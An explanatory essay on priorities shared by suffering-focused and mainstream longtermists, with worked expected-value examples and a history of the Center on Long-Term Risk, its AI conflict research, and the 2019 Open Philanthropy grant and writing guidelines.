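# Organizations and funders working on priorities shared by suffering-focused and mainstream longtermists

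## What do suffering-focused and mainstream longtermists both want?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Suffering-focused longtermists want above all to prevent suffering, while mainstream longtermists also give great weight to bringing about a large and flourishing future. A few organizations work on problems that both groups want solved, mainly conflict between advanced AI systems, misuse of AI by cruel or fanatical people, and the treatment of minds unlike ours. These organizations include the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) and the Sentience Institute.

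### Two kinds of longtermist

According to Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, longtermism requires only two premises: that we can influence the long-term future as well as the near term, and that what happens in the long-term future is very important. Neither premise mentions happiness or human beings, so someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering is as much a longtermist as someone who wants a thriving galactic civilization.

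Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering, usually severe suffering (Knutsson and Vinding, *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, 2024). *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) notes that most of these views are pluralistic, meaning they hold that other things matter too. The views still differ greatly. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni) describes some on which we may accept more suffering only in return for a much greater amount of good, and stricter ones on which no amount of good can make up for certain kinds of suffering. It also describes a neighboring position, the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

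Mainstream longtermists often reason from classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, and their conclusions depend heavily on the size of the future. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) quotes a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10<sup>14</sup> lives lie ahead and are on average clearly good, then lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. This result depends on future lives being good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* objects that prominent arguments for preventing extinction tend to assume this and then project it across millions or billions of years, when most forecasts become unreliable within decades.

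### Existential risks and s-risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The comparison with past suffering comes from the researcher Tobias Baumann, and *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) adopts his wording. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) instead compares an s-risk's scale with the suffering we should expect in the future and could do something about.

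Existential catastrophes and s-risks overlap only partly. A sudden, painless extinction that left a lifeless planet would be an existential catastrophe with hardly any suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes the reverse case, a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals in which some event adds 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Humanity would have kept nearly all its potential, since there would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. But this would still be an s-risk, because the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone now alive by more than a million billion to one. An AI system that escaped human control could cause a disaster of both kinds if it ended humanity's prospects and then ran vast numbers of suffering minds because they were useful for some unrelated goal.

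DiGiovanni calls that last case an incidental s-risk, a side effect of somebody's other plans. He distinguishes it from natural s-risks, such as the suffering of animals on distant planets that nobody helps, and from agential s-risks, which someone brings about on purpose. Conflict between AI systems counts as agential, even if no system values suffering for its own sake. If two powerful systems want different things and fail to strike a deal, one may threaten to create whatever the other most wants to prevent. If the other cares about suffering, suffering is the obvious threat. Carrying out the threat leaves everyone worse off than a settlement would have. States have the same incentive to settle and still go to war, and DiGiovanni expects the well-studied causes of war between rational parties to apply to AI systems too.

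### A worked example

Scoring three possible futures under each view shows where the two groups agree and disagree. All the scores and probabilities are invented.

| Future or change | Mainstream view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Flourishing future | +100 | −1 |
| Future of large-scale conflict | −50 | −100 |
| One percentage point moved from conflict to flourishing | +1.5 | +0.99 |
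| One percentage point moved from extinction to survival | +0.85 | about −0.11 |

The −1 may look perverse. Even a splendid civilization will contain some illness, accident and grief, and the view in the right-hand column counts these without giving credit for the happiness around them. The zero for extinction fits Knutsson's remark that nothing is bad about a lifeless planet that stays lifeless. (The scores leave out the suffering and deaths that extinction itself might involve, which both sides would count against it.)

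Now consider a project that moves one percentage point of probability from conflict to flourishing. On the mainstream view, conflict is worth −50 and flourishing 100, so the project gains 0.01 × 150 = 1.5. On the suffering-focused view, conflict is worth −100 and flourishing −1, so it gains 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. A second project moves one point from extinction to survival, where survival means a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of conflict. On the mainstream view, survival is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, so the project gains 0.85. On the suffering-focused view, survival is worth −0.9 − 10 = −10.9, so the project loses about 0.11.

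Only the sign of each score matters here, because each view has its own scale and 1.5 can't be compared with 0.99. Preventing conflict has a positive score for anyone who ranks a flourishing future above a future of conflict, whatever the exact numbers. It can therefore be a shared priority, meaning work that both groups judge valuable by their own standards. Preventing extinction has a positive score only for people who think survival is better than extinction on average, which depends on how they weigh happiness against suffering and how likely they think the bad futures are.

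The Center on Long-Term Risk essay makes the same point by comparing preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, some wonderful and some horrifying. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than your exchange rate, which is how much happiness you would require to make up for a given amount of suffering. In the example, a suffering-focused person would start to favor survival if they scored flourishing above roughly +11, or at just +2 if the chance of conflict fell from 10% to 1%. The mainstream verdict would also reverse if the chance of conflict given survival passed two thirds. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. Althaus and Gloor report that notable effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) had privately put the ratio of future happiness to suffering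 at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor agreed that happiness would probably predominate, but thought this estimate far too confident.

Real projects are less clear-cut than the two in the table. Baumann (2020) notes in *Common ground for longtermists* that large-scale conflict also raises the risk of extinction or collapse, so work against conflict will also save some worlds. By the invented scores, that side effect would cancel the benefit for the suffering-focused view only if the work moved about nine points from extinction to survival for every point it moved out of conflict. Cost also matters. Preventing a point of conflict is worth more than preventing a point of extinction in both columns, but there may be few points of conflict to prevent if, as DiGiovanni thinks, the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. A mainstream longtermist can therefore agree that the work is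 good and still put most of her money elsewhere.

Besides conflict, Baumann's list of common ground includes concern for all sentient beings, possibly including nonbiological ones, and political safeguards against a permanent dictatorship, especially one led by people with malevolent traits. These match the other two areas the organizations work on. Both areas already attract some mainstream interest. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, for example, lists s-risks, the moral status of digital minds and catastrophic misuse of AI among its "emerging priorities".

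Aligning AI with human intentions, probably the best-known longtermist project, is less clearly a shared priority, so two people who both say they work on "AI safety" may have little common ground. DiGiovanni grants that alignment could prevent some s-risks, since an uncontrolled system might run suffering minds or start conflicts. But it could also give a malevolent ruler an obedient AI, and an almost successful attempt might produce a system that tracks suffering closely but increases it because of an error. He doubts that marginal work on alignment robustly reduces s-risks.

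### Why some suffering-focused people support preventing extinction anyway

A suffering-focused person may have reasons to support human survival despite a negative score in the table. One is moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral view is right. If she put both columns on a single scale, which is a contested step, she would favor the project to prevent extinction once she gave the mainstream view about an 11% chance of being correct. Another reason is option value, since humanity can keep reflecting and act on what it learns if it survives. DiGiovanni replies that s-risks tend to arise in futures no longer guided by ordinary human values, where the option is worth little.

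Baumann gives three further reasons. Work to prevent nuclear war may make politics more stable, which is good on either view. If humanity died out, a crueler alien civilization might settle the space we would have used, in which case extinction should no longer be valued at zero. Someone can also prioritize suffering and still value preserving humanity for its own sake.

The remaining reason is cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay urged people who work on s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future, and to complement their efforts by addressing what could go wrong. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) had similarly recommended making an intergalactic future good if it happens, without opposing other people's dreams of one, even though he expected space colonization to increase total suffering.

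### Moral trade and simple overlap

A compromise of this kind can amount to moral trade, an exchange between people with different values that leaves each better off by their own values. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria, who is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor, and each thinks the world is better for it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies the idea to a struggle for power. He imagines that deep ecologists, who want to keep wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it, have equal chances of controlling the first human-level AI. If victory is worth 100 to the winner and defeat 0, fighting is worth 50 to each side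 in expectation. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with insects, because the ecologists care most about diversity and large animals. Each side would then get about 60 for certain.

Overlap is simpler than compromise because neither side concedes anything. A utilitarian and a Hindu may campaign together for vegetarianism for different reasons, which Ord calls a local alliance. Vinding's *Why altruists should be cooperative* (2020) likewise treats gains from compromise separately from cooperation toward shared ends. If a mainstream donor funds a suffering-focused researcher's work on AI conflict because she thinks it is good value, they are allies without having made a trade.

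Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) sketches a possible trade between longtermists. People who want to reduce suffering would accept others' ambitions to colonize space. In return, those hoping to colonize space would work more on making colonization humane and well governed, and less on making it likely. Invented scores illustrate how both sides could gain. If the mainstream side moves one point from extinction to survival and a fifth of a point from conflict to flourishing, and the suffering-focused side drops its opposition, the suffering-focused side gains about 0.09 instead of losing 0.11, and the mainstream side gains 1.15.

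Mainstream longtermists already wanted less conflict. If they would have worked on reducing it without a deal, suffering-focused longtermists gain nothing by giving up their opposition in return. Ord says such deals need counterfactual trust, meaning that each party has to believe the other would not have acted the same way without the deal. He thinks this is a big obstacle to moral trade and hard to police, because people often don't know what they themselves would have done. It is even harder with organizations. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that the other side may have planned to make a concession anyway. The same problem affects the 2019 guidelines on grants and communication, and any estimate of what joint funding added.

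### The organizations and their funders

Two of the four organizations mainly do research and two mainly give money away. DiGiovanni names technical work on AI conflict as a focus of both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The last two rows of the table list the main outside funders.

| Organization | Founded | Other names | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2013 | Foundational Research Institute until 2020 | Studies how to reduce s-risks, especially those from conflict between AI systems |
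| Sentience Institute | 2017 | None | Studies moral circle expansion (growth in the range of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account) and attitudes to digital minds, meaning computer systems that have or appear to have mental faculties, with or without subjective experience |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | 2019 | Polaris Ventures from July 2022, now Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that funds work on reducing future suffering, much of it concerned with AI |
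| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | None | Funds research on how AI systems, and the people and institutions using them, can reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 as an independent organization | Began as GiveWell Labs, now Coefficient Giving | Large mainstream funder whose causes include risks from advanced AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | None | Organizes grants for the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, largely with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |

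## How did the Center on Long-Term Risk change its work and its message?

The Center on Long-Term Risk used to argue publicly for suffering-focused ethics. It now mostly does AI research that people with other values can also support, and it explains its work differently to outsiders, though its own values have changed very little.

### From a volunteer project to a London charity

In July 2013 Brian Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to name a new organization that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Volunteers did all the work of the new Foundational Research Institute in 2013. It spent nothing that year and $28,422 in 2014, according to *Transparency* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026).

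The Institute grew out of a Swiss student group and became part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. For 2018, the foundation planned to give the Institute a third of its budget. The rest was for organizing effective altruists in German-speaking countries, raising money for charities (much of it from professional poker players) and studying the suffering of wild animals.

Over the next two years the Foundation handed over its community work and made s-risks its main focus. It moved from Berlin to London in late 2019 to attract staff and work more closely with researchers there and in Oxford. In March 2020 it renamed the Institute the Center on Long-Term Risk. *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2020) explains that the old name seemed grandiose for such a small group, and that British law restricts the word "institute". The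 Foundation kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, but used it in the tagline and mission statement.

The Center's operations moved to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. The Foundation went into liquidation in December 2024 and stopped operating in 2025. It advised its supporters to back the Center.

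### Less advocacy, more research on conflict

The Foundation's priorities shifted towards preventing conflict between AI systems. Its list of research topics for 2018 began with ethics and ended with AI conflict. On ethics, staff wanted to know how tranquilism, roughly the view that an experience is as good as it can be when it contains no craving for change, might fit into population ethics, and which views on population ethics the public and effective altruists hold. A year later, *Our plans for 2019* (Torges and Vollmer, 2018) put preventing AI conflict first among the areas where the Foundation most wanted progress, and by the end of 2019 it was the main subject of research.

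*Our plans for 2020* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019) gives the organization's fullest explanation of the change. Until 2018, people working on s-risks had collaborated little with those working on existential risks, although both groups worried about AI and held overlapping philosophical views. The organization thought its work on s-risks got less attention than it could have as a result. Staff repeatedly asked other longtermists for feedback, and in response they decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks. They also encouraged other people focused on s-risks to do the same, and visited other research groups to interest them in the work.

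According to the same account, the organization considered the research more pressing anyway. If so, it gave up advocacy partly as a concession to other longtermists and partly because it already wanted to, which is the problem of counterfactual trust that Ord describes. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change the feedback caused. Funding is also relevant, since Open Philanthropy awarded the Foundation $1 million in 2019, the year both sides agreed on guidelines for writing about the long-term future.

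The Center on Long-Term Risk also said less in public out of caution. In its 2023 fundraiser, it wrote that much of its research remained unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful. It didn't specify the harm there, but one obvious worry is that a vivid account of the worst outcomes could help someone who wanted to make threats.

Torges and Vollmer admitted that they had changed strategy too slowly. Their fundraising had suited established charities, while the best opportunities now seemed to be individual scholars and little-known groups. A year later the organization acknowledged that it had underestimated how much the new focus would change everyone's daily work and had published less research than intended.

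### The 2019–20 research agenda

The organization set out its new work in a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), first released at the end of 2019. Clifton, who was then completing a doctorate in statistics, wanted to prevent "cooperation failures" between people or systems that have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion and situations in which everyone ends up worse off because each pursues their own interest. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) kept this subject as its main priority for 2021.

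One of his examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither swerves, each scores −10. If you think the other driver will swerve with probability *q*, swerving is worth *q* − 1 to you on average, and driving on is worth 11*q* − 10. The two are equal when *q* is 0.9, so there is an equilibrium in which each driver swerves nine times out of ten. They then crash once in every hundred games, although both would prefer never to crash.

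In a game of chicken, a driver can do better by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve. But both drivers have this incentive, and if both act on it, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, may similarly rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats. Making the systems more transparent might help, since each side could see the other's commitment coming. It might also make things worse, because these commitments only work if the other side can see them.

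Clifton starts with the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for why rational states go to war. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, they may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or the thing they want may be impossible to divide. Clifton sets aside the third explanation using an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they instead run a simulation that both trust and give the territory to the simulated winner, the values rise to 60 and 40. The losing country still has to honor the result, so lack of trust and private information remain the main obstacles.

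Clifton thinks advanced AI could change both, because AI systems may be able to rewrite themselves, create successors and model each other better than people can. His six topics are below.

| Topic | What Clifton wanted to find out | Could a reader with any values accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | How power will be distributed when transformative AI arrives, and which distribution is least likely to lead to catastrophe | Mostly, though people will disagree about the dangers of concentrated power |
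| Credibility | How AI systems could make believable promises and threats, for example by inspecting each other's code | Yes |
| Bargaining | Which ways of bargaining rational parties would prefer to destructive conflict | Yes, if the parties' interests are the only ones at stake |
| Current AI systems | How training several systems together affects whether they cooperate | Yes |
| Humans in the loop | How people who use or oversee AI systems behave in dealings between humans and AIs | Yes |
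| Foundations of agency | How agents with limited computing power should decide, and whether they should consider links between their choices and outcomes that aren't causal | Yes, though interest in the second question depends on one's decision theory |

Clifton could write in neutral terms because he usually treats conflict as a waste of resources, which anyone has reason to avoid, whatever their goals. The bargaining section, for example, discusses surrogate goals, an idea from Tobias Baumann. An AI system would have an extra goal that its owners don't care much about, so that anyone wanting to threaten it would target that goal instead of something that matters to them. Carrying out the threat would then do little harm, whether the owners mainly care about suffering, happiness or money.

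Strategy and governance is less neutral. Clifton notes that a single dominant actor would seem to reduce the risk of conflict, but he doubts it is that simple and asks which policies could shift the balance of power without severe side effects. Some people in both groups of longtermists mainly fear a permanent dictatorship, and they would be much more reluctant to support a dominant actor.

A bargain can also benefit the parties while being terrible for others. Two AI companies might settle a dispute by dividing a data center full of suffering digital minds, without either company wasting anything. Someone focused on suffering therefore can't assume that all cooperation is good, and needs the further premise that the worst suffering is more likely to come from conflict, especially threats, than from peaceful deals. The organization held this view, and wrote in its preface to the agenda that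 strategic threats against altruistic values might be "among the largest sources of expected suffering". Readers who didn't share that view could still find most of the research useful.

The organization left out several subjects that it considered very important but outside the agenda's scope, including sadism and other kinds of malevolence, the rights of sentient digital minds, attempts to align AI that almost succeed, and population ethics. Suffering-focused and mainstream longtermists disagree most directly about population ethics, so omitting it made the agenda easier to share, but the agenda also omitted malevolence and digital minds, which are priorities for both groups.

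### Evidence from the workshops

The organization held three workshops in 2019. The ones in Berlin and near London were for junior or mixed groups of researchers. The one in the San Francisco Bay Area, on "preventing disvalue from AI", lasted two and a half days and attracted 21 specialists in AI safety and strategy, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics 4.5. On average, they thought the workshop was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

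The guest list is better evidence of reach than the ratings. Busy researchers from leading institutions spent more than two days on a subject that had received little outside attention before 2018. The host collected the ratings from people who had chosen to attend. Most people can only guess what a few missed days of work would have been worth, and the organization didn't explain how it weighted the answers. At a 2022 retreat for people interested in s-risks, the equivalent figure was 8.1 times, about twice as high. That event may have been better, but its participants were probably also more committed to the cause. The organization reported that its workshops had led several researchers to become more involved, but it didn't name them or describe their work, which would have made the evidence stronger.

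The Center made modest claims in its later reports. In 2022, staff had individual contact with more than 150 people who might contribute to its mission, and thought that perhaps five to ten could prove very valuable. They said their community had grown about as much as the year before, and that their outreach was limited partly because s-risks need to be discussed carefully.

### How the Center described itself

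In its plans for 2018, the Foundation described the Institute's work as "advocacy and research" on reducing the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. A year later, Torges and Vollmer dropped the advocacy and described the Foundation's work as "research on how to do the most good in terms of reducing suffering". At the end of 2019, the organization was building a community to work on "reducing risks of astronomical suffering". In its 2023 fundraiser, the Center kept that goal but wrote more about AI. It said that the worst outcomes would most likely involve transformative AI, so it tried to make such systems safer and counted its work as AI safety.

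*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) puts AI first, describing the Center as "addressing the worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI systems", and gives reducing s-risks as the purpose. The 2026 mission statement in *About us* (Center on Long-Term Risk) repeats the quoted words almost exactly but doesn't mention s-risks or suffering. The Center also removed "The case for suffering-focused ethics" from its website's main menu, where an earlier version had listed it among the fundamentals.

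The Center is still open about its ethics. Lower down, *About us* names reducing involuntary suffering as the Center's main ethical focus and adds that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". A short summary of the website still mentions s-risks in its first sentence. But visitors now read about the AI problem before the moral view, and can agree that the problem matters without accepting the view.

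The advice to donors broadened too. In 2018 Torges and Vollmer recommended the Foundation to people who held some form of suffering-focused ethics and wanted to improve the long-term future. They thought donating to it could also make sense for people who considered s-risks unusually neglected or were very pessimistic about the future. They advised undecided donors to give elsewhere that year because the Foundation's finances had improved.

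The 2019 advice set three conditions for donors. First, they should prioritize the long-term future. Second, they should be reasonably confident in the organization's strategy, for example by giving at least a 5–10% chance to transformative AI arriving within 20 years. Third, they should hold at least one of three views: that suffering-focused ethics deserves significant weight, that s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures, or that work on s-risks is neglected and reasonably tractable. A classical utilitarian could meet the third condition by holding either of the last two views. The organization referred anyone who didn't meet the conditions to a donor lottery or to EA Funds, which makes grants on donors' behalf.

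By 2023 the Center was giving four kinds of donor separate reasons to support it. Some might want to reduce s-risks, and others might care about AI conflict more broadly. A third group might be interested in acausal interactions, in which an agent's choice matters because it is correlated with the choices of similar agents elsewhere, even though it doesn't cause them. The last group might value the Center's general research for longtermists, on subjects such as AI timelines and malevolent leaders, or its summer fellowship, whose alumni had gone on to other longtermist organizations. The Center admitted that it hadn't systematically assessed its effect on their careers.

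The fundraiser also included endorsements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former lead researcher at the Center who had moved to OpenAI, called AI cooperation and reducing s-risks a high priority "almost regardless of your values". Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that someone was doing the Center's job and credited it with occasional small amounts of progress, but thought it spent effort on obvious dead ends. Because charities choose their own testimonials, the reservations are more informative to donors than the praise. The Center set no moral conditions for donors in its 2025 appeal, which sought $400,000, mainly for new staff and computing costs.

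### Doubts, departures and current work

In January 2025 Clifton, by then executive director, stepped down because he was increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether work on s-risks reduces or increases total suffering in expectation (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures, to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this work avoided the same problem.

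In the worked example above, moving probability from conflict to flourishing was good on both views, but Clifton questioned whether anyone can know that a real project has that effect. He also thought we might be clueless about attempts to increase total welfare generally, in which case mainstream longtermists have the same problem. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue. They started research on "strategic readiness" to identify when an intervention is robust enough to use and what might make it backfire.

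The Center also turned toward the wider AI safety field. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) argued that many promising ways to reduce s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. The Center therefore planned to put most of its research effort into language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and assess. It had a practical reason to work on shared problems, since most of the people who could use the results worked elsewhere.

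Taylor's time at the Center illustrates both the overlap between suffering-focused and mainstream longtermist priorities and its limits. She led the Center's research for about half a year without holding suffering-focused views, then left in August 2025 for Forethought, another research organization. The Center regretted her departure, which suggests that a mainstream longtermist could do the job well. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities, largely because her ethics differed from the Center's. She and Clifton are now trustees, according to *Team* (Center on Long-Term Risk).

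Cook has led the Center alone since then, as managing director. The last annual review is the one that Cook (2025) published in December 2025, and the latest general update, *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), covers the first half of 2026. There are two main research agendas:

- **Model personas.** Niels Warncke and his colleagues study how language models acquire bundles of related character traits, and how training can prevent bad ones. The team recently decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, which might be spiteful, sadistic or eager to punish.
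- **Safe Pareto improvements.** Anthony DiGiovanni leads work on changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The Center published an agenda on these in April 2026. It covers tests of AI models, basic theory and ways to automate the research, and aims to stop early decisions in AI development from ruling such improvements out.

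The second agenda grew directly out of Clifton's 2020 agenda, which the Center describes in *Research* (Center on Long-Term Risk) as still influential, especially on this work. Progress has been slow because very few people work on it, so the Center arranged a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find future staff.

The rest of the community work, which Santeri Tani now manages, has recovered after staff departures reduced it in 2024 and 2025. The summer fellowship took eight people in 2026, up from four the year before, and six of the eight worked on personas. In June the Center also started a program for research affiliates, who work independently on s-risks and can pursue subjects outside its two agendas.

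## What were the 2019 grant and communication guidelines, and were they a fair exchange?

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded $1 million to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent of what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Around the same time, the Foundation and Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote two sets of guidelines on how longtermists should write about the future. Under these guidelines, suffering-focused authors would write less about how bad the future might be, and mainstream authors would write more about how it could go wrong. The Foundation thought both sides would gain. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked for the Foundation's research institute, asked whether Open Philanthropy was paying partly to silence pessimists.

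The exchange was probably good for people who mainly wanted more research on s-risks, but it was worse for those who wanted to argue in public that suffering deserves priority, and some of them had never agreed to it.

### The grant

The grant provided half a million dollars a year for two years, about half of the Foundation's 2020 budget of $994,000. It supported part of the Foundation's research and its general operations.

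Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that work this speculative and focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent" about the Foundation's work so far, although it liked some projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the Foundation and other grantees in the area to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community, which suggests it cared at least as much about relations within that community as about research on s-risks.

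Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel investigated the grant. The Foundation's staff reviewed the public description before it appeared, so they knew that it would disclose their new funder's ambivalence. The description doesn't mention any guidelines.

### The Foundation's guidelines

Four of the Foundation's staff had started drafting in March 2019. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, were worried about violence. They feared that a reader of suffering-focused writing might decide that human extinction would be a good thing, and then try to cause it or sabotage other people's efforts to prevent it. They thought this was much more likely if someone held three beliefs at once:

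1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. You should always do whatever has the best expected results by your own lights, even if it goes against common-sense morality and the values of almost everyone else.
3. It is good to take your explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

A pessimist would attack people only if they also disregarded others' rights and took philosophical ideas seriously enough to act on them. Removing any one of these three beliefs would therefore be enough to prevent the danger. The Foundation already argued against ignoring common-sense morality, and it didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it regarded as central to effective altruism. Some readers would become reckless consequentialists whatever the Foundation wrote, but it could at least avoid turning them into pessimists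 too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that suffering-focused writing turns 1,000 readers into pessimists. If 2% of them are reckless consequentialists, and half of those take ideas seriously enough to act, then ten readers have the dangerous combination. Halving the number of pessimists would leave five, but it would also keep 495 harmless people from adopting a view that might be correct. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if five people could do enormous damage. But arguing against recklessness well enough to halve the share of reckless readers would also leave five, without anyone having to keep quiet about the future.

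Vollmer and colleagues had other reasons for caution. They expected that attempts to cause extinction would fail or backfire, plausibly increasing suffering. They also thought mistrust could shut suffering-focused researchers out of work on AI alignment and make it harder to recruit good people. They expected cooperation to bring joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior alignment researchers and "increased access to large donors". They considered many of their recommendations worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

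The main recommendation was to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how bad the future could be overall. Authors who were determined to discuss the deeper questions should "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best opposing arguments. The suggested reading for this included Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Before publishing, authors should imagine their least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person might come to favor extinction. They could still circulate riskier material privately among researchers, as the Foundation itself had done.

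The staff also told authors about their work on a new definition of s-risks, which would focus on the worst outcomes. This would make cooperation easier, because the existing definition could cover even an overwhelmingly happy future, which mainstream longtermists would hardly want to prevent.

The Foundation said that people who committed or advocated serious violence of a kind that almost everyone considers wrong were unwelcome in the community, and that readers should report them to Vollmer. Beckstead explained that robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause clearly counted, while stealing an unattended laptop for the same cause did not, because it involved no violence. Beckstead still thought that effective altruists should strongly discourage many acts like the laptop theft.

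### Beckstead's guidelines

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for mainstream organizations and authors. He wanted them to acknowledge that humanity might avoid extinction and still end up with a deeply flawed future, for example because of conflict between AI systems or a single dominant power with bad principles. He also wanted them to avoid implying that longtermism is only about extinction, and to state the assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it would be very good for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

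Beckstead asked authors to mention, where appropriate, ways to reduce astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment that aim above all to limit the damage. He put this request in bold because it mattered especially to the Foundation. The request applied only if the author felt comfortable following it and thought it might help, the audience was receptive to unusual ideas, and the author followed the Foundation's guidelines. Mainstream authors who wrote about the subject therefore had to be careful too.

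| | Foundation's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended authors | Anyone writing from a suffering-focused perspective, including academics | Mainstream organizations and individuals writing about longtermism and existential risk |
| The future | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, and preferably not how bad the future could be overall | Acknowledge that the future could be badly flawed even without extinction |
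| Ethics | Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views | State assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
| The other side's work | Consider acknowledging that preventing extinction and ensuring a flourishing future are also ways to improve the long term | Where appropriate, mention ways to reduce astronomical harms |
| Extremism | Promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context | Draw attention to moral uncertainty, moral trade and the danger of acting alone |
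| Advice before publishing | Ask people with different values, or Vollmer or Lukas Gloor | For foundational works, ask someone familiar with s-risks, such as Vollmer or Gloor |
| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Both documents are explicit about honesty. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie or distort their views. Beckstead thought it would be counterproductive for authors to treat ideas as more plausible than they found them, cite work that didn't deserve it, or support proposals they thought unpromising.

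Five organizations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. So did Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, all prominent writers on the long-term future. The Foundation had also named two Oxford research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, among the intended audience, but neither is listed as an endorser. Stefan Torges, who ran the Foundation with Vollmer, wrote to Knutsson that the Global Priorities Institute had reservations because it was an academic body.

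### What Knutsson could show

Knutsson was a doctoral student at Stockholm University in 2019, and the Foundation's research institute still listed him on its website. Torges sent him both documents on July 18. He objected to them and left the institute's website soon afterwards. In October he published a long essay (Knutsson 2019) on what he saw as a pattern of troubling behavior among effective altruists and existential risk researchers, and the guidelines were perhaps his most important example.

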